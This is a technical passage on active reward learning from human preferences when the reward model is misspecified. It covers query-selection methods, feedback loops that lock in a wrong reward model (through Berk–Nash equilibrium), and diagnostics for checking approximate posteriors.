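The distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two samples, and λ sets how much resemblance matters. With λ = 1, a query that cuts the distance by 10 per cent gets a factor of 0.1, and one that leaves it unchanged gets 0. With λ = 0.25, the same two queries get 0.775 and 0.75, so resemblance barely affects the ranking.

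The third factor favours queries for which the best model f̄ lies between the truth f* and the current prediction f̂. At such a query, an answer that pulls the prediction towards the truth also pulls it towards the best model. The learner has access to neither f* nor f̄, so it trains a substitute model g that fits the answers so far but differs from f̂. The factor rises with how far g differs from f̂, relative to a threshold τ.

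The theorem that Tang and colleagues give to support this step is false as stated. Under the theorem, if f̂ is far enough from f̄, then f̄ must lie between f̂ and f*. Suppose that the truth, f*, is 0 everywhere and the model class contains only two constant functions, 1 and −5. The best model, f̄, is 1. If the learner's current fit, f̂, is −5, it is 6 away from the best model, well beyond the required distance of 2, but the truth lies between the two. The distance between f̂ and f̄ is therefore not enough to determine which side of f̄ the truth is on. R-IDeA may still work, but its third factor is better understood as a preference for queries on which two plausible fits differ.

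Tang and colleagues compared R-IDeA with random selection, with information gain alone, and with the first two factors together, which they call R-I. They used three simulated problems with misspecified models:

- fitting a line to the quadratic curve with 10 queries, repeated 20 times
- locating two sound sources with 30 measurements, when the model has the wrong signal strength and background level
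- choosing 10 times within 24 hours to measure a drug's concentration, when the model has the wrong account of how the body absorbs the drug

R-IDeA had the lowest error on all three problems in the main comparisons. On the sound and drug problems, its queries were also the least representative of the target, so how representative they were cannot alone explain its advantage. On the line problem, the interaction term is always zero, so the improvement must have come from a smaller estimation error. A version that used the true f̄ instead of g performed about the same there.

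R-IDeA's results depend on its settings, λ and τ. With λ = 0.25, it did worse than random selection on the drug problem and on a version of the curve with an added cubic term. With λ = 1, it did worse than random selection on the sound problem, but better than information gain alone. The best τ also varied between problems. Tang and colleagues leave the choice of settings for future work, and a learner that can ask only a few questions would have to use some of the answers for a representative test set to find good settings.

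The rule also needs a sample from the target distribution. A preference learner with a fixed pool may have one, but a company lacks one if it does not know which prompts its users will write. None of the three problems involved preferences, and the largest had only a few unknown parameters.

### Gibbs optimal design

Changing the selection rule leaves the wrong likelihood in place when the learner updates its beliefs. Another group of methods changes the update as well. Generalised Bayesian updating, also called Gibbs inference, replaces the likelihood with a loss function:

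posterior ∝ prior × exp(−ω × loss)

The learning rate ω sets how strongly the answers count. With ω = 1 and the negative log-likelihood as the loss, the update is Bayes' rule.

Overstall and colleagues use this update to plan a whole set of queries in advance. They score each possible plan by how well it would estimate the parameter that minimises the expected loss, since no true parameter exists. Calculating the score requires a stand-in for the true answers, so they use a second, more flexible model called the designer distribution. It can, for example, give each distinct query its own average answer, unrelated to the others. Such a model would be useless for prediction, but using it avoids planning the queries around the assumption that may be wrong.

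In an example with 16 queries, three variables and ten coefficients, the standard plan under the assumed model used 16 different queries. The Gibbs plan repeated enough queries to leave six spare answers, which let the learner estimate the noise in the answers without relying on the model. If the assumed model is right, the Gibbs plan is 85 per cent as efficient as the standard one.

The repeats don't move the limit to the target distribution. Under squared-error loss, the parameter being estimated is still (FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀμ, which depends on the queries. Scoring a single plan by simulation is also computationally demanding, because it requires a numerical optimisation for every simulated set of answers, and often a second one to find the parameter being estimated.

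### Robust information gain

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) object in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* that a designer distribution close to the truth is often unavailable. Their method keeps the assumed model but uses the same loss to update beliefs and to choose queries. It replaces expected information gain with a Gibbs version, which averages the change in beliefs over possible answers and gives less weight to answers that are likely contamination under that loss.

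For yes/no preferences, the practical choice of loss is the negative log-likelihood with ω below 1. In the earlier example, two equally likely reward models give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for a query. With ω = 0.6, one answer moves the odds to 3.7 to 1 instead of 9 to 1, and the query's gain falls from 0.368 to 0.178 nats. The learner becomes confident more slowly, so it may ask a wider range of questions for longer. But ω multiplies every divergence in Berk's sum by the same number, so for a given mix of queries the posterior settles on the same wrong model. The even gamble for $10 still has a gain of zero.

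Other losses can change the limit. Barlas and colleagues prefer weighted score matching, which reduces the influence of answers far from what the model predicts. But this loss requires the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the answer, which does not exist when the answer is a choice between A and B.

Barlas and colleagues tested the method on four simulated problems, each under three conditions: a correct model, outliers in the data, and the wrong noise distribution. In one problem, a simulated person chose between two baskets of goods in each of 10 queries. With ω = 0.6, the method had a low prediction error in all three conditions. Its caution was a disadvantage in the other problems. When the model of drug concentrations was correct, the method learned more slowly than standard Bayesian selection. With outliers and ω = 0.2, the version based on the log-likelihood became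 less accurate as it collected more data.

The researchers set the learning rate ω separately for each problem, at values from 0.2 to 1, and their version of score matching has three further settings. They note that the method would benefit from a way to choose ω before any data arrive. They also describe a worst-case approach that Abdulsamad and colleagues published in 2026 as analogous to lowering ω, so it probably has the same limit.

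Tang and colleagues found R-IDeA to be the best method on a drug problem, but when Barlas and colleagues tested it on misspecified drug problems, its error was so high that they left it out of the plot. Tang and colleagues had given the learner the wrong curve, while Barlas and colleagues corrupted the answers or changed their noise, and allowed only 5 measurements instead of 10. For a preference learner, misclicks resemble the corrupted answers, and a reward function that omits loss aversion resembles the wrong curve, so a repair that handles one fault may fail on the other.

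## Can the chosen questions keep a wrong reward model in place?

In the earlier example with one-unit and four-unit differences, the learner settles on a weight of 0.50 wherever it starts. Even after asking only one-unit questions, it would rate a four-unit question 1.4 times as informative as a one-unit question, so it would switch to four-unit questions.

Other learners may never switch. Their beliefs determine which queries they ask, the mix of queries determines which wrong model fits best, and that model determines the next queries. This feedback loop can have more than one stable state, and a few early answers can decide which one the learner reaches.

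### Two contexts and one weight

Suppose a person prefers longer answers in context A, such as explanations of a difficult subject, and shorter ones in context B, such as quick factual questions. Each query compares two replies that differ by one unit of length. The true log-odds of choosing the longer reply are +1 in A and −1 in B, which correspond to probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. The reward model has a single weight w for length, so it must predict the same probability in both contexts. If a share a of the queries comes from A, the best-fitting weight satisfies

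1 / (1 + exp(−w)) = 0.73a + 0.27(1 − a)

With an even mix of queries from A and B, the best-fitting w is 0. If the learner instead takes 90 per cent of its queries from A whenever its estimate of w is positive, and 90 per cent from B whenever it is negative, the best-fitting w is +0.78 in the first case and −0.78 in the second. Each estimate therefore leads the learner to choose queries that confirm it.

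The 90 per cent figure is an assumption. The table shows how the result changes with the share of queries from the context whose preference matches the sign of the current weight.

| Share from the matching context | Long-run weight | Chance of ever losing a lead of ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 60% | +0.19 or −0.19 | 16% |
| 75% | +0.47 or −0.47 | 0.9% |
| 90% | +0.78 or −0.78 | 0.04% |
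| 99% | +0.98 or −0.98 | 0.006% |

The last column measures how firmly the learner is stuck. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the estimated weight is positive exactly when more answers have favoured the longer reply than the shorter one. At 90 per cent, a learner with a positive weight gets an answer favouring the longer reply 68 per cent of the time, so the lead tends to grow. The chance that a lead of k answers ever shrinks to zero is exp(−k|w|), where w is the long-run weight. The learner reaches a lead of ten after about 24 answers on average, well within a session of 60 questions.

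If the share is below 50 per cent, the learner mostly asks about the context that contradicts its current weight, and the answers push the weight back towards zero.

The locked-in model can be worse than one that ignores length. If people use the system equally in both contexts, a length weight of 0.78 has an expected loss 0.184 nats above the minimum set by the person's own randomness, compared with 0.111 for a weight of zero. Yet on the learner's own queries, the model correctly predicts that the person will choose the longer reply 68 per cent of the time.

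### How strongly must beliefs affect the queries?

The choice of context can depend on the weight only through the way the learner gets its queries, because the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't link the two. For example, a company might draw queries from the logs of an assistant already in use. If the assistant writes long replies, people who want explanations may use it more, and people who want a quick fact may go elsewhere.

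A's share of the queries is also unlikely to jump when the weight crosses zero. If the share changes gradually, the loop sustains itself only if the share responds strongly enough to the weight. Near an even mix, raising A's share by 10 percentage points raises the best-fitting weight by about 0.185. A small positive weight therefore persists only if each 0.1 of weight raises A's share by more than 5.4 points.

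Suppose the log-odds of drawing a query from A equal k times the current weight. The threshold is k = 2.16. At k = 2, the learner returns to an even mix of queries and a weight of zero. At k = 3, it settles at a weight of +0.82 or −0.82 and draws 92 per cent of its queries from one context.

Forced exploration helps more when the change is gradual. At k = 3, drawing at least 28 per cent of the queries evenly from the two contexts removes both wrong resting points. With the abrupt 90 per cent rule, drawing half the queries this way only moves the resting points to +0.37 and −0.37.

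Dividing each answer's loss by its selection probability would bring the weight back to zero under either rule. Zero is the best single weight for an even mix of contexts, but with it the model still predicts a 50% chance for each option in every comparison. Giving the model a separate weight for each context would fix the underlying fault. The model could then learn B's weight of −1 even if only a tenth of the queries came from B, though more slowly.

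### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Economists have studied the same loop in people and firms whose actions affect the data they learn from. Esponda and Pouzo (2016), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a formal account of where it can settle. Their concept combines Berk's result about the best-fitting wrong model with the idea of an equilibrium from game theory. For a single learner, a mix of actions is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

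- every action in the mix is optimal under that belief
- the belief gives probability only to models that minimise the average KL divergence from the truth, weighted by how often the mix uses each action

For a fixed mix of queries, the second condition is Berk's limit. The first condition makes the mix depend on the belief. Beliefs about the consequences of actions only have to be the best available in the learner's class of models here, rather than correct, as an ordinary Nash equilibrium requires.

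Esponda and Pouzo prove that at least one such equilibrium exists when the sets of actions and outcomes are finite and the class of models meets three requirements. The parameters must lie in a closed and bounded set, and the predictions must change continuously with them. Any model that rules out a possible outcome must have models arbitrarily close to it that allow every possible outcome. A Bradley–Terry model with bounded weights satisfies all three, and it meets the last because it never gives an answer zero probability.

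They show why the last requirement matters with an example in which action A succeeds 25 per cent of the time and action B succeeds 75 per cent of the time. The agent considers only two models. In the first, A never succeeds and B succeeds 75 per cent of the time. In the second, both succeed 25 per cent of the time. The agent prefers A under the first model and B under the second. If A ever succeeds, the agent rules out the first model and takes B from then on, even though the first model gives B's success rate exactly. No equilibrium exists, and the agent's final belief depends on early outcomes as well as on the actions it settles into. An approximate posterior that deletes reward models creates a similar dependence on early answers.

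The main theorem is that if behaviour settles down, it settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. It does not guarantee that behaviour will settle. The proof assumes that agents maximise their immediate payoff and that small random changes to the payoffs break ties. A partial converse covers equilibria in which all the best-fitting models predict the same consequences for the actions the agent takes. Each such equilibrium can be reached from some prior if the agent can make mistakes in choosing actions and these mistakes shrink to zero over time.

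According to the theory, an equilibrium belief can be wrong only about actions the agent never takes if the class contains a correct model, but without one it can stay wrong even about actions the agent takes all the time. In the two-context example, the answers to a tenth of the queries keep contradicting the model, but they are too few to change the best fit.

### Loops that reinforce and loops that correct

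Knowing the equilibria does not tell a designer which one a learner will reach. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, answer this by tracking the share of past actions of each kind. They prove that these shares eventually determine the belief, up to an error that vanishes. The belief in turn selects the next action, and each new action moves the shares slightly:

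new shares = old shares + (latest action − old shares) / (number of actions so far)

Here "latest action" is a list with a 1 for the action taken and a 0 for every other. The shares therefore drift towards the actions chosen under the current belief. In the two-context example, if more than half the past queries came from A, the weight is positive and A's share moves towards 90 per cent; if less than half did, it moves towards 10 per cent. An even mix is also an equilibrium, provided that the learner may choose either way when the weight is zero, but any imbalance drives the shares away from it. Esponda and colleagues call such an equilibrium repelling and prove that the shares converge to it with probability zero.

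They also prove a general result for reinforcing loops with a single unknown parameter. It requires that each mix of actions has a unique best-fitting model, and that actions can be ordered so that higher actions lead to higher estimates and higher estimates lead to higher actions. If every equilibrium with a single action is also stable against small changes in the mix, then with probability one the learner eventually repeats one action for ever. The two-context example fits this result if each lottery over contexts, 90–10 or 10–90, counts as one action.

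Feedback between an agent's choices and its beliefs can also push it away from its current wrong model. In one of Esponda and colleagues' examples, an outcome occurs 75 per cent of the time after the first action and 25 per cent after the second, but the agent believes that its action makes no difference. It prefers the first action when it thinks the outcome is unlikely and the second when it thinks it is likely. Each action therefore produces evidence that favours the other. The agent never settles on either action, but the share of each converges to one half.

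Even a correcting loop may not lead to a correct belief, as Esponda and Pouzo's example of a monopolist shows. The monopolist sells 34 units on average at a price of 2, and 2 units at a price of 10. It assumes that demand is a straight line, with a slope and intercept within limits that exclude the true values. If it always charges one of these prices, any best-fitting line favours charging the other. In equilibrium, it charges 2 in 35 out of 36 periods, and its beliefs about average sales remain wrong.

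With three actions, each action's share of past choices may never settle. Esponda and colleagues construct a case in which the belief produced by the first action favours the second, the belief produced by the second favours the third, and the belief produced by the third favours the first. Equal shares are a repelling equilibrium, so the shares keep cycling around it. Each cycle takes longer than the last because a new choice changes the shares less as the record grows.

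### Can a search for information create a loop?

The first equilibrium condition barely constrains a learner that maximises expected information gain. Once its belief has concentrated on one reward model, every query has an expected gain of zero, so any mix of queries meets the condition. The relevant ranking of queries is the one the learner makes while its posterior is narrow but still has some width.

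In the two-context example, the reward model ignores context, so it makes the same prediction for A and B, and all queries have the same expected information gain at every stage. A learner that breaks ties at random chooses queries in roughly the same proportions as the pool, and no loop arises. A loop is also impossible in the straight-line simulations by Sloman and colleagues, because the choice of queries does not depend on the answers.

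A small change to the replies is enough to create one. Suppose the longer reply contains a factual error in every A query, and the shorter reply contains one in every B query. The learner already has the correct penalty for an error, one point of score, so it predicts log-odds of w − 1 for the longer reply in A and w + 1 in B. The true log-odds are zero in both, because the error exactly offsets the person's preference about length.

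As before, a narrow posterior makes the information gain roughly proportional to p(1 − p), which peaks at a predicted probability p of 0.5. If w is positive, the prediction for A is closer to 0.5 than the prediction for B, so the learner asks about A. The answers there fit w = 1. With that weight, the learner correctly predicts 0.5 in A but predicts 0.88 in B, where the true probability is also 0.5. It rates an A query 2.4 times as informative as a B query, so it never asks about B, which would expose the error. A learner whose weight is negative early on gets stuck at −1 in the same way.

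If the errors are in the opposite replies, the loop corrects itself. A positive weight now makes B queries look more informative, and their answers push the weight down. A negative weight leads to A queries, whose answers push it up. The weight ends near zero, with an even mix of A and B queries. The selection rule and the person's preferences about length are the same in both versions, so whether a loop arises must also depend on the pool of queries.

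### Queries drawn from the current policy

A policy is the rule by which a robot or other agent chooses its actions. In preference-based reinforcement learning, the policy trains on the reward model while the system is still collecting answers. If the system asks only about the policy's recent behaviour, the reward model influences which data it is later trained on. This may plausibly produce the dependence assumed in the two-context example, but asking about recent behaviour also has a clear advantage.

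Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that informative queries often concern behaviour the policy has already abandoned, a problem they call query-policy misalignment. In a simple task, an agent had to cross a square to reach a goal. Random selection and selection by disagreement between reward models both often picked movements outside the area that the current policy visited. Answers about those movements could improve the reward model overall without helping the policy much. The agent learned faster when queries covered only recent movements.

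Hu and colleagues' full system chooses pairs at random from the ten most recent trajectories, which are recordings of the agent's behaviour. They compared it with two established systems, PEBBLE and SURF, which picked the pairs on which three reward networks disagreed most. The tests covered six simulated walking, running and standing tasks and three robot-arm tasks, with five runs of each. Every system could ask the same number of queries on each task, and a program answered them using the true reward. Hu and colleagues' system learned substantially better than both of the others on all six movement tasks, and they also report gains on the arm tasks.

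The new system changes more than query selection. It also takes half of the experience it uses to train the policy from recent trajectories, and it cuts each labelled pair into several shorter training examples. When Hu and colleagues added the changes to PEBBLE one by one, recent queries helped, but the full benefit also required recent experience. In a more direct test, they kept the rest of the system the same but drew 20 or 50 per cent of the queries from the agent's whole history, and performance fell on the movement tasks they tested.

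This is good evidence for asking about recent behaviour when answers are scarce and the aim is to improve the current policy, but it is weak evidence about whether the choice of questions can lock in a wrong reward model. The program's answers always followed one reward function, which a neural network could probably approximate well, so there was little misspecification to sustain a feedback loop. Hu and colleagues also judged success by the policy's performance, which is a poor measure of the reward model's accuracy in states the policy did not visit. In some of the harder tasks, progress stalled after the system stopped receiving answers, as one would expect if the reward model was accurate mainly around the policy's earlier behaviour.

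Queries about the policy's recent behaviour correct overrating better than underrating. If the reward model overrates a type of behaviour, the policy will try it, the system will ask about it, and the answers will lower its score. The policy avoids behaviour that the model underrates, so the system has no recent examples of it to ask about. The same asymmetry made averages too low in the earlier bandit examples, where a learner dropped options after a bad start. Random actions by the policy can produce new examples, but whether they reach the underrated behaviour depends on the task.

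Some amounts of exploration hurt performance in Hu and colleagues' test, yet those amounts would not be enough to break the abrupt loop. In the two-context example, drawing 20 per cent of the queries evenly from both contexts lowers the weight from 0.78 to 0.61, and drawing 50 per cent lowers it to 0.37. If a designer can identify a missing feature such as context, adding it to the reward model is probably better than giving up so many policy-relevant queries.

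### Misjudging how reliable a person is

A learner can also misjudge how reliably the person chooses. Many reward learners multiply the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a rationality parameter β, which plays the same role as the sensitivity ε in the gamble simulations. At β = 0, the person chooses at random, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the option with the higher score.

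If all the answers come from one person with a constant β, assuming the wrong value does little harm in the long run, because the fitted scores stretch or shrink to compensate, as they do for a wrong sensitivity. Rescaling the scores can't correct the error if β varies between questions. Suppose the better reply leads by 2 points in both a short pair and a long pair, but the person reads the short pair carefully (β = 1) and skims the long one (β = 0.25). They choose the better reply 88 per cent of the time in the short pair and 62 per cent in the long one. A learner that assumes β = 1 for both will mistake carelessness for near-indifference and conclude that the lead in the long pair is only 0.5 points.

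With several teachers, the learner can also choose which one to ask. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a less rational teacher is often more informative. A perfectly rational teacher always picks the option with the higher score, which doesn't show how much higher it is. A teacher who sometimes errs will err more often when the scores are close, so the error rate shows how far apart they are.

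Barnett and colleagues tested this on simulated restaurant recommendations with three unknown weights and 21 teachers, whose β values ranged from 0 to 4. For each random pair of restaurants, the learner chose the teacher whose answer would, in expectation, most improve its beliefs. Over 100 queries, this method worked better than always asking the most rational teacher, always asking one with β = 1, or picking one at random. The learner started with highly rational teachers and moved to less rational ones as its uncertainty shrank.

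The learner knew every teacher's true β, which Barnett and colleagues acknowledge may not be possible in practice. A wrong value can distort the reward difference that the learner infers. Suppose that option A leads option B by 3 points and that two teachers can compare them. The learner knows that the careful teacher's β is 2, but it believes the careless teacher's β is 1 when it is actually 0.5. It would then infer the correct lead of 3 points from the careful teacher's answers, but a lead of only 1.5 from the careless teacher's.

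With a narrow posterior, the expected information gain from asking a teacher is roughly proportional to β²p(1 − p), calculated with the β that the learner assumes. When the estimated lead is above 1.66 points, the learner calculates that the careful teacher's answer is too predictable and asks the careless one, whose answers pull the estimate down. Below 1.66, it asks the careful teacher, whose answers pull the estimate up. The estimate therefore settles at 1.66, with about 74 per cent of the questions going to the careless teacher, which the learner misjudges. The estimate would settle at 1.83 if the learner picked a teacher at random each time, and at 3 if it asked only the careful teacher.

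The answers contain the evidence needed to correct this. The careful teacher chooses A 99.8 per cent of the time and the careless one 82 per cent, and no single lead can produce both figures if their β values are 2 and 1. A learner that treated the careless teacher's β as unknown could estimate it from pairs that both teachers had judged. But it would need many such answers, because the careful teacher chooses the wrong option only about once in 400 comparisons.

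## How can one tell that the posterior is misdirecting the questions?

Someone has to test a reward model to find evidence against it, such as the two teachers' incompatible error rates. Several tests are practical while the system is still collecting answers, but each misses some faults.

### Are the answers more surprising than predicted?

If a model gives answer "A" a probability p, the expected loss on that query under that prediction is h(p). The surprise test records p just before each answer, then compares the average loss with the average of h(p). With an exact posterior and a correct model, the two differ only by chance. This holds under active selection too, because the system makes each prediction after choosing the query and before seeing the answer.

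Suppose the model gives the favoured option a probability of 0.9 in each of 100 queries, but people choose that option only 75 times. The average log loss is 0.65 nats, compared with an expected 0.33. The loss on a single answer has a standard deviation of 0.66, so the average has a standard error of 0.066 and the gap is five standard errors. An overconfident posterior, overfitting or a change in what people want could cause this gap.

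The test has blind spots, which follow from the formula for a single answer:

loss − expected loss = (p − y) × ln(p/(1 − p))

Here y is 1 if the answer is "A" and 0 if it is "B". The difference is zero at p = 0.5, whatever the person answers. Selection by expected information gain favours queries with predictions near 0.5, so the test is weak on many of the queries the learner chooses.

It is also a poor test for misspecification. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model rescales the scores until these differences average zero over the fitted answers, so in the long run even a badly wrong reward model passes on its own mix of queries. In the two-teacher example, the average log loss is 0.038 nats higher than expected on the careless teacher's answers and 0.108 nats lower on the careful teacher's. These differences cancel when weighted by how often the learner asks each teacher. Testing each teacher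 separately would reveal the misspecification, but the careful teacher's gap reaches two standard errors only after about 130 of that teacher's answers, or roughly 500 questions in all.

A model can also pass a test of predictive loss when its estimates of epistemic uncertainty are poor. For example, one posterior might be split evenly between two reward models, which give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 that a person will prefer the first option, while another is certain that the probability is 0.5. Both posteriors predict 0.5, so they have the same loss on any single answer, but the query has expected information gain only under the split posterior.

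### A random audit set

The surprise test can only use questions that somebody asks. In the speed-and-caution example, after ten more questions about the difference between the weights, the mean-field learner expects an average squared error of 1.14 on the next such question, noise included. The exact posterior gives 1.07, which is too close for the test to show a problem. The learner never asks about the sum of the weights, where it would expect 1.12 and the exact posterior gives 4.8.

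A random audit set can include questions that the learner would not choose. Before learning starts, an engineer draws queries at random, from the target distribution if possible and otherwise from the pool, and removes them from the pool. People answer them, but the system never trains on the answers or uses them to choose a query. If engineers repeatedly adjusted the learner to do well on the audit set, the set would gradually become training data.

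A proportion measured on 200 audit queries has a standard error of at most about 0.035. Answering the queries takes 10 to 17 minutes at the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, but almost 17 hours at the five minutes that Gleave and Irving assume for each comparison of summaries.

To check calibration, *RewardUQ* groups predictions by their probability and averages the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies in each group. This measure tends to overstate miscalibration when the audit set is small. For example, if the predictions for the favoured option are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and 200 answers are split into ten groups of 20, even a perfectly calibrated model will show an average gap of about 0.07. With three groups, the gap is about 0.04.

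One can also use the audit set to compare the model with a second one trained on the same number of answers to randomly chosen queries. If the two models pick different winners for 20 per cent of the audit queries, the difference in accuracy has a standard error of about three percentage points. The comparison can reveal a difference of six or seven points, but not a difference of two. It also doubles the number of training answers needed, so it is better suited to a pilot study than to use in every session.

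A poor result shows that selection is not helping, but not that the posterior is the cause. Farquhar compared two approximations on handwritten digits, a variational method called Radial and Monte Carlo dropout. Radial did slightly better when the networks trained on the selected data without correction weights, and dropout did clearly better with them, although the weights did not change the quality of either approximation. Farquhar tentatively suggests instead using the posterior to choose test queries for a fixed model, estimating that model's loss with LURE, and taking a faster fall in the estimate's error as the sign of a better posterior. Radial did better on this test with both image data sets.

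Random audits easily miss rare situations. If one query in a hundred concerns medical advice, a random audit of 200 queries will contain no such queries 13 per cent of the time.

### Does the estimated uncertainty predict the errors?

The engineer needs to test the epistemic uncertainty estimates separately, by calculating the rank correlation between them and the prediction errors across the audit queries. Audit queries are better for this than selected ones, which all have high estimated uncertainty and so leave little variation to correlate.

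Gleave and Irving's highest correlation was 0.36, and they had an oracle that supplied the true answer probabilities. A single answer from a person is a much noisier measure. Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for two groups of queries, and the true probability is 0.7 in one group and 0.5 in the other. The average squared error is 0.21 in the first group and 0.29 in the second, but the error on a single answer is either 0.09 or 0.49. It takes about 46 queries in each group for the difference to reach two standard errors. Asking the same audit query several times reduces the noise. Using a later version of the reward model as a substitute for the truth requires no extra answers, but it misses any error that the two versions share.

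Even an exact posterior would not give a correlation of 1, so the result needs a baseline. One option is to draw a reward model from the posterior, treat it as the truth, and recalculate the correlation, averaging over many draws. An observed correlation far below this average suggests that the posterior is uncertain about the wrong queries. The test cannot detect an error of scale, because such an error leaves the ranks unchanged.

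### Predicting several answers together

The coin-flip posterior and the evenly split posterior make the same prediction for a single answer but different predictions for pairs of answers. If the person answers the same query twice, the split posterior gives two "A" answers a probability of (0.9² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.41, while the coin-flip posterior gives them 0.25.

A joint-prediction test scores groups of answers. For an ensemble, the engineer multiplies each member's probabilities for all the answers in a group, averages these products over the members, and takes the negative logarithm of that average. If one of the two reward models is right, the split posterior has an average loss of 1.16 nats per pair of answers, compared with 1.39 for the coin-flip posterior. If the person chooses at random, the split posterior's average loss rises to 1.65, while the coin-flip posterior's stays at 1.39.

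The joint loss on two answers equals the loss on the first plus the loss on the second after a Bayesian update on the first. The joint loss therefore measures how well the posterior would update on an answer, which a selection rule relies on. Wang's active learning task, which depends on correlations between inputs, tests a similar ability.

The queries in a group have to be related, because the answers to two random queries from a large pool may be almost unrelated. Large groups are also a problem for small ensembles. In an ensemble of five, one member may happen to fit a long series of answers best and dominate the average, which then provides little information about the other four.

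### Comparing the rankings with a long sampling run

All the tests so far examine predictions, but the harm comes from the ranking of queries. An engineer can check the ranking on a version of the problem small enough for a long sampling run, for example one with a few features and a few hundred queries. The engineer gives the fast approximation and the sampler the same answers, uses each to rank the same pool of queries by expected information gain, and compares the two rankings.

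A simple check is to count how many queries rank in the top 20 under both the fast approximation and the long run. With a pool of 1,000, two unrelated rankings would share 0.4 on average. But near-ties can swap places harmlessly, so a better measure is the share of the available gain that the learner loses by following the approximate ranking, with gains calculated using the posterior from the long run. In the speed-and-caution example, the loss is 86 per cent. Running the approximation twice with different random seeds shows how much of the disagreement is only noise. The answers used for these checks should come from a session in which the approximation chose the queries, because those choices can create the correlations that the approximation omits.

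The reference run can itself be wrong. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) cites a demonstration that a standard convergence check can miss bias in a funnel-shaped posterior, even with very long chains. The small problem may also be unrepresentative. Farquhar argues that assuming independent weights can be very restrictive in a small network but much less so in a large one, so a bad result on a small network may overstate the problem in a large one.

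### Simulated users

Simulation-based calibration needs neither human answers nor an exact posterior. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, introduced it for ordinary data sets. Adapted to a preference learner, it has four steps:

1. Draw a reward model from the prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Let the learner run a session, with simulated answers that follow the true model's probabilities.
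3. Take 99 independent draws from the approximate posterior at the end.
4. For some quantity, such as the score gap between two options, count how many draws fall below the true value.

If inference is exact, every count from 0 to 99 is equally likely. This also holds for actively chosen queries, because the selection probabilities cancel in the exact posterior. A histogram of the counts over many sessions shows the kind of error. A posterior that is too narrow produces a ∪ shape, because the true value often falls above or below most of the draws, and one that is too wide produces a ∩ shape. A sloped histogram indicates bias.

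In the example with one reward weight, if the approximate posterior had one fifth of the exact variance, the true weight would fall outside its middle 90 per cent in 46 per cent of sessions instead of 10 per cent. A hundred simulated sessions would make that obvious. If the variance were only 10 per cent too small, the true weight would fall outside in 11.9 per cent of sessions, and detecting the error would take about 1,000 simulated sessions.

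Checking several quantities distinguishes errors in the posterior's shape from errors in its scale. Under the mean-field approximation, the histogram would be ∪-shaped for the sum of the speed and caution weights and ∩-shaped for their difference. If the posterior were instead too narrow by the same factor in every direction, both histograms would be ∪-shaped.

Talts and colleagues found that simulation-based calibration immediately exposed a variational approximation that badly misjudged the slope in a simple linear regression. But a learner that ignores every answer and returns the prior passes the usual version, because the truth and the draws then come from the same distribution. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) detect such a learner by also ranking the probability that each reward model gives to the simulated answers.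 For example, after five answers to the query with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, the true model fits better than the false one 99 per cent of the time. A learner that ignored the answers would still draw the false model half the time, so the true model would rank too high too often.

The method requires a new fit for every simulated session, which is practical for a head on a frozen language model but hardly for a model that needs fine-tuning each time. The method also averages over the whole prior, so it can miss a fault confined to a small region, or opposite faults in two regions that cancel out.

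Säilynoja and colleagues therefore start from the answers already collected. They draw a reward model from the current posterior, simulate new answers from it, refit to the old and new answers together, and rank the original draw among draws from the new posterior. In their example with 50 groups of five observations, this version found a fault that the ordinary version missed even with many simulations.

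Säilynoja and colleagues argue that simulations started from the approximate posterior can still reveal its errors, because biased inference is very unlikely to stay consistent as more data come in. The speed-and-caution example supports this if the learner refits. After one simulated answer about the sum, the mean-field learner computes a variance of 0.32 for the sum, while the actual squared error averages 0.64. If the learner instead uses its last posterior as the prior, the computed variance is 0.32 and the average squared error is 0.28, so the check misses the overconfidence. A learner that has permanently deleted a reward model also passes the check, because the simulations never use that model.

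### The importance sampling diagnostic

A quicker check works on a single fitted posterior. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, take draws from the approximate posterior and calculate a ratio for each:

ratio = (prior × probability of the answers) / approximate density

The ratio's numerator is the exact posterior up to a constant factor, which does not affect the result. A very large ratio means that the approximation gives that reward model far too little probability. Yao and colleagues fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest ratios and report its shape parameter k̂, which is higher when the tail is heavier. They regard an approximation as good if k̂ is below 0.5, usable up to 0.7 and unreliable above that. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015), which introduced the method, also sets its warning threshold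 at 0.7.

If a Gaussian approximation is too narrow, the true shape parameter k is 1 minus the ratio of the approximate variance to the exact variance. It is 0.8 when the approximate variance is one fifth of the exact variance and 0.1 when it is 10 per cent too small. If the approximation is too wide, the importance ratios have an upper limit and the diagnostic does not detect the error, so it cannot explain why a learner keeps asking questions when it should stop.

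The k diagnostic also cannot show whether the ranking of queries has become worse. In the speed-and-caution example, k is 0.90 for the mean-field posterior and 0.81 for the uniformly rescaled one. Both values are above the threshold, even though the rescaled posterior chooses the right question.

With many weights, k̂ can be high even when the predictions are fine. If each of 4,096 independent weights has a variance 10 per cent too small, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of 4.5, so a few draws outweigh all the others. Yao and colleagues think a high k̂ in such cases correctly indicates a poor approximation to the joint distribution. They advise against calculating k̂ for one weight at a time, partly because the exact density of a single weight is usually unknown.

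A low k̂ does not prove that the approximate posterior is good. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) found poor approximations with low values. If the true posterior has two separate peaks and the approximation covers only one, the draws never reach the other and the importance ratios look normal. Ensembles and dropout lack a density to use as the denominator of these ratios, so the diagnostic does not apply to them directly.

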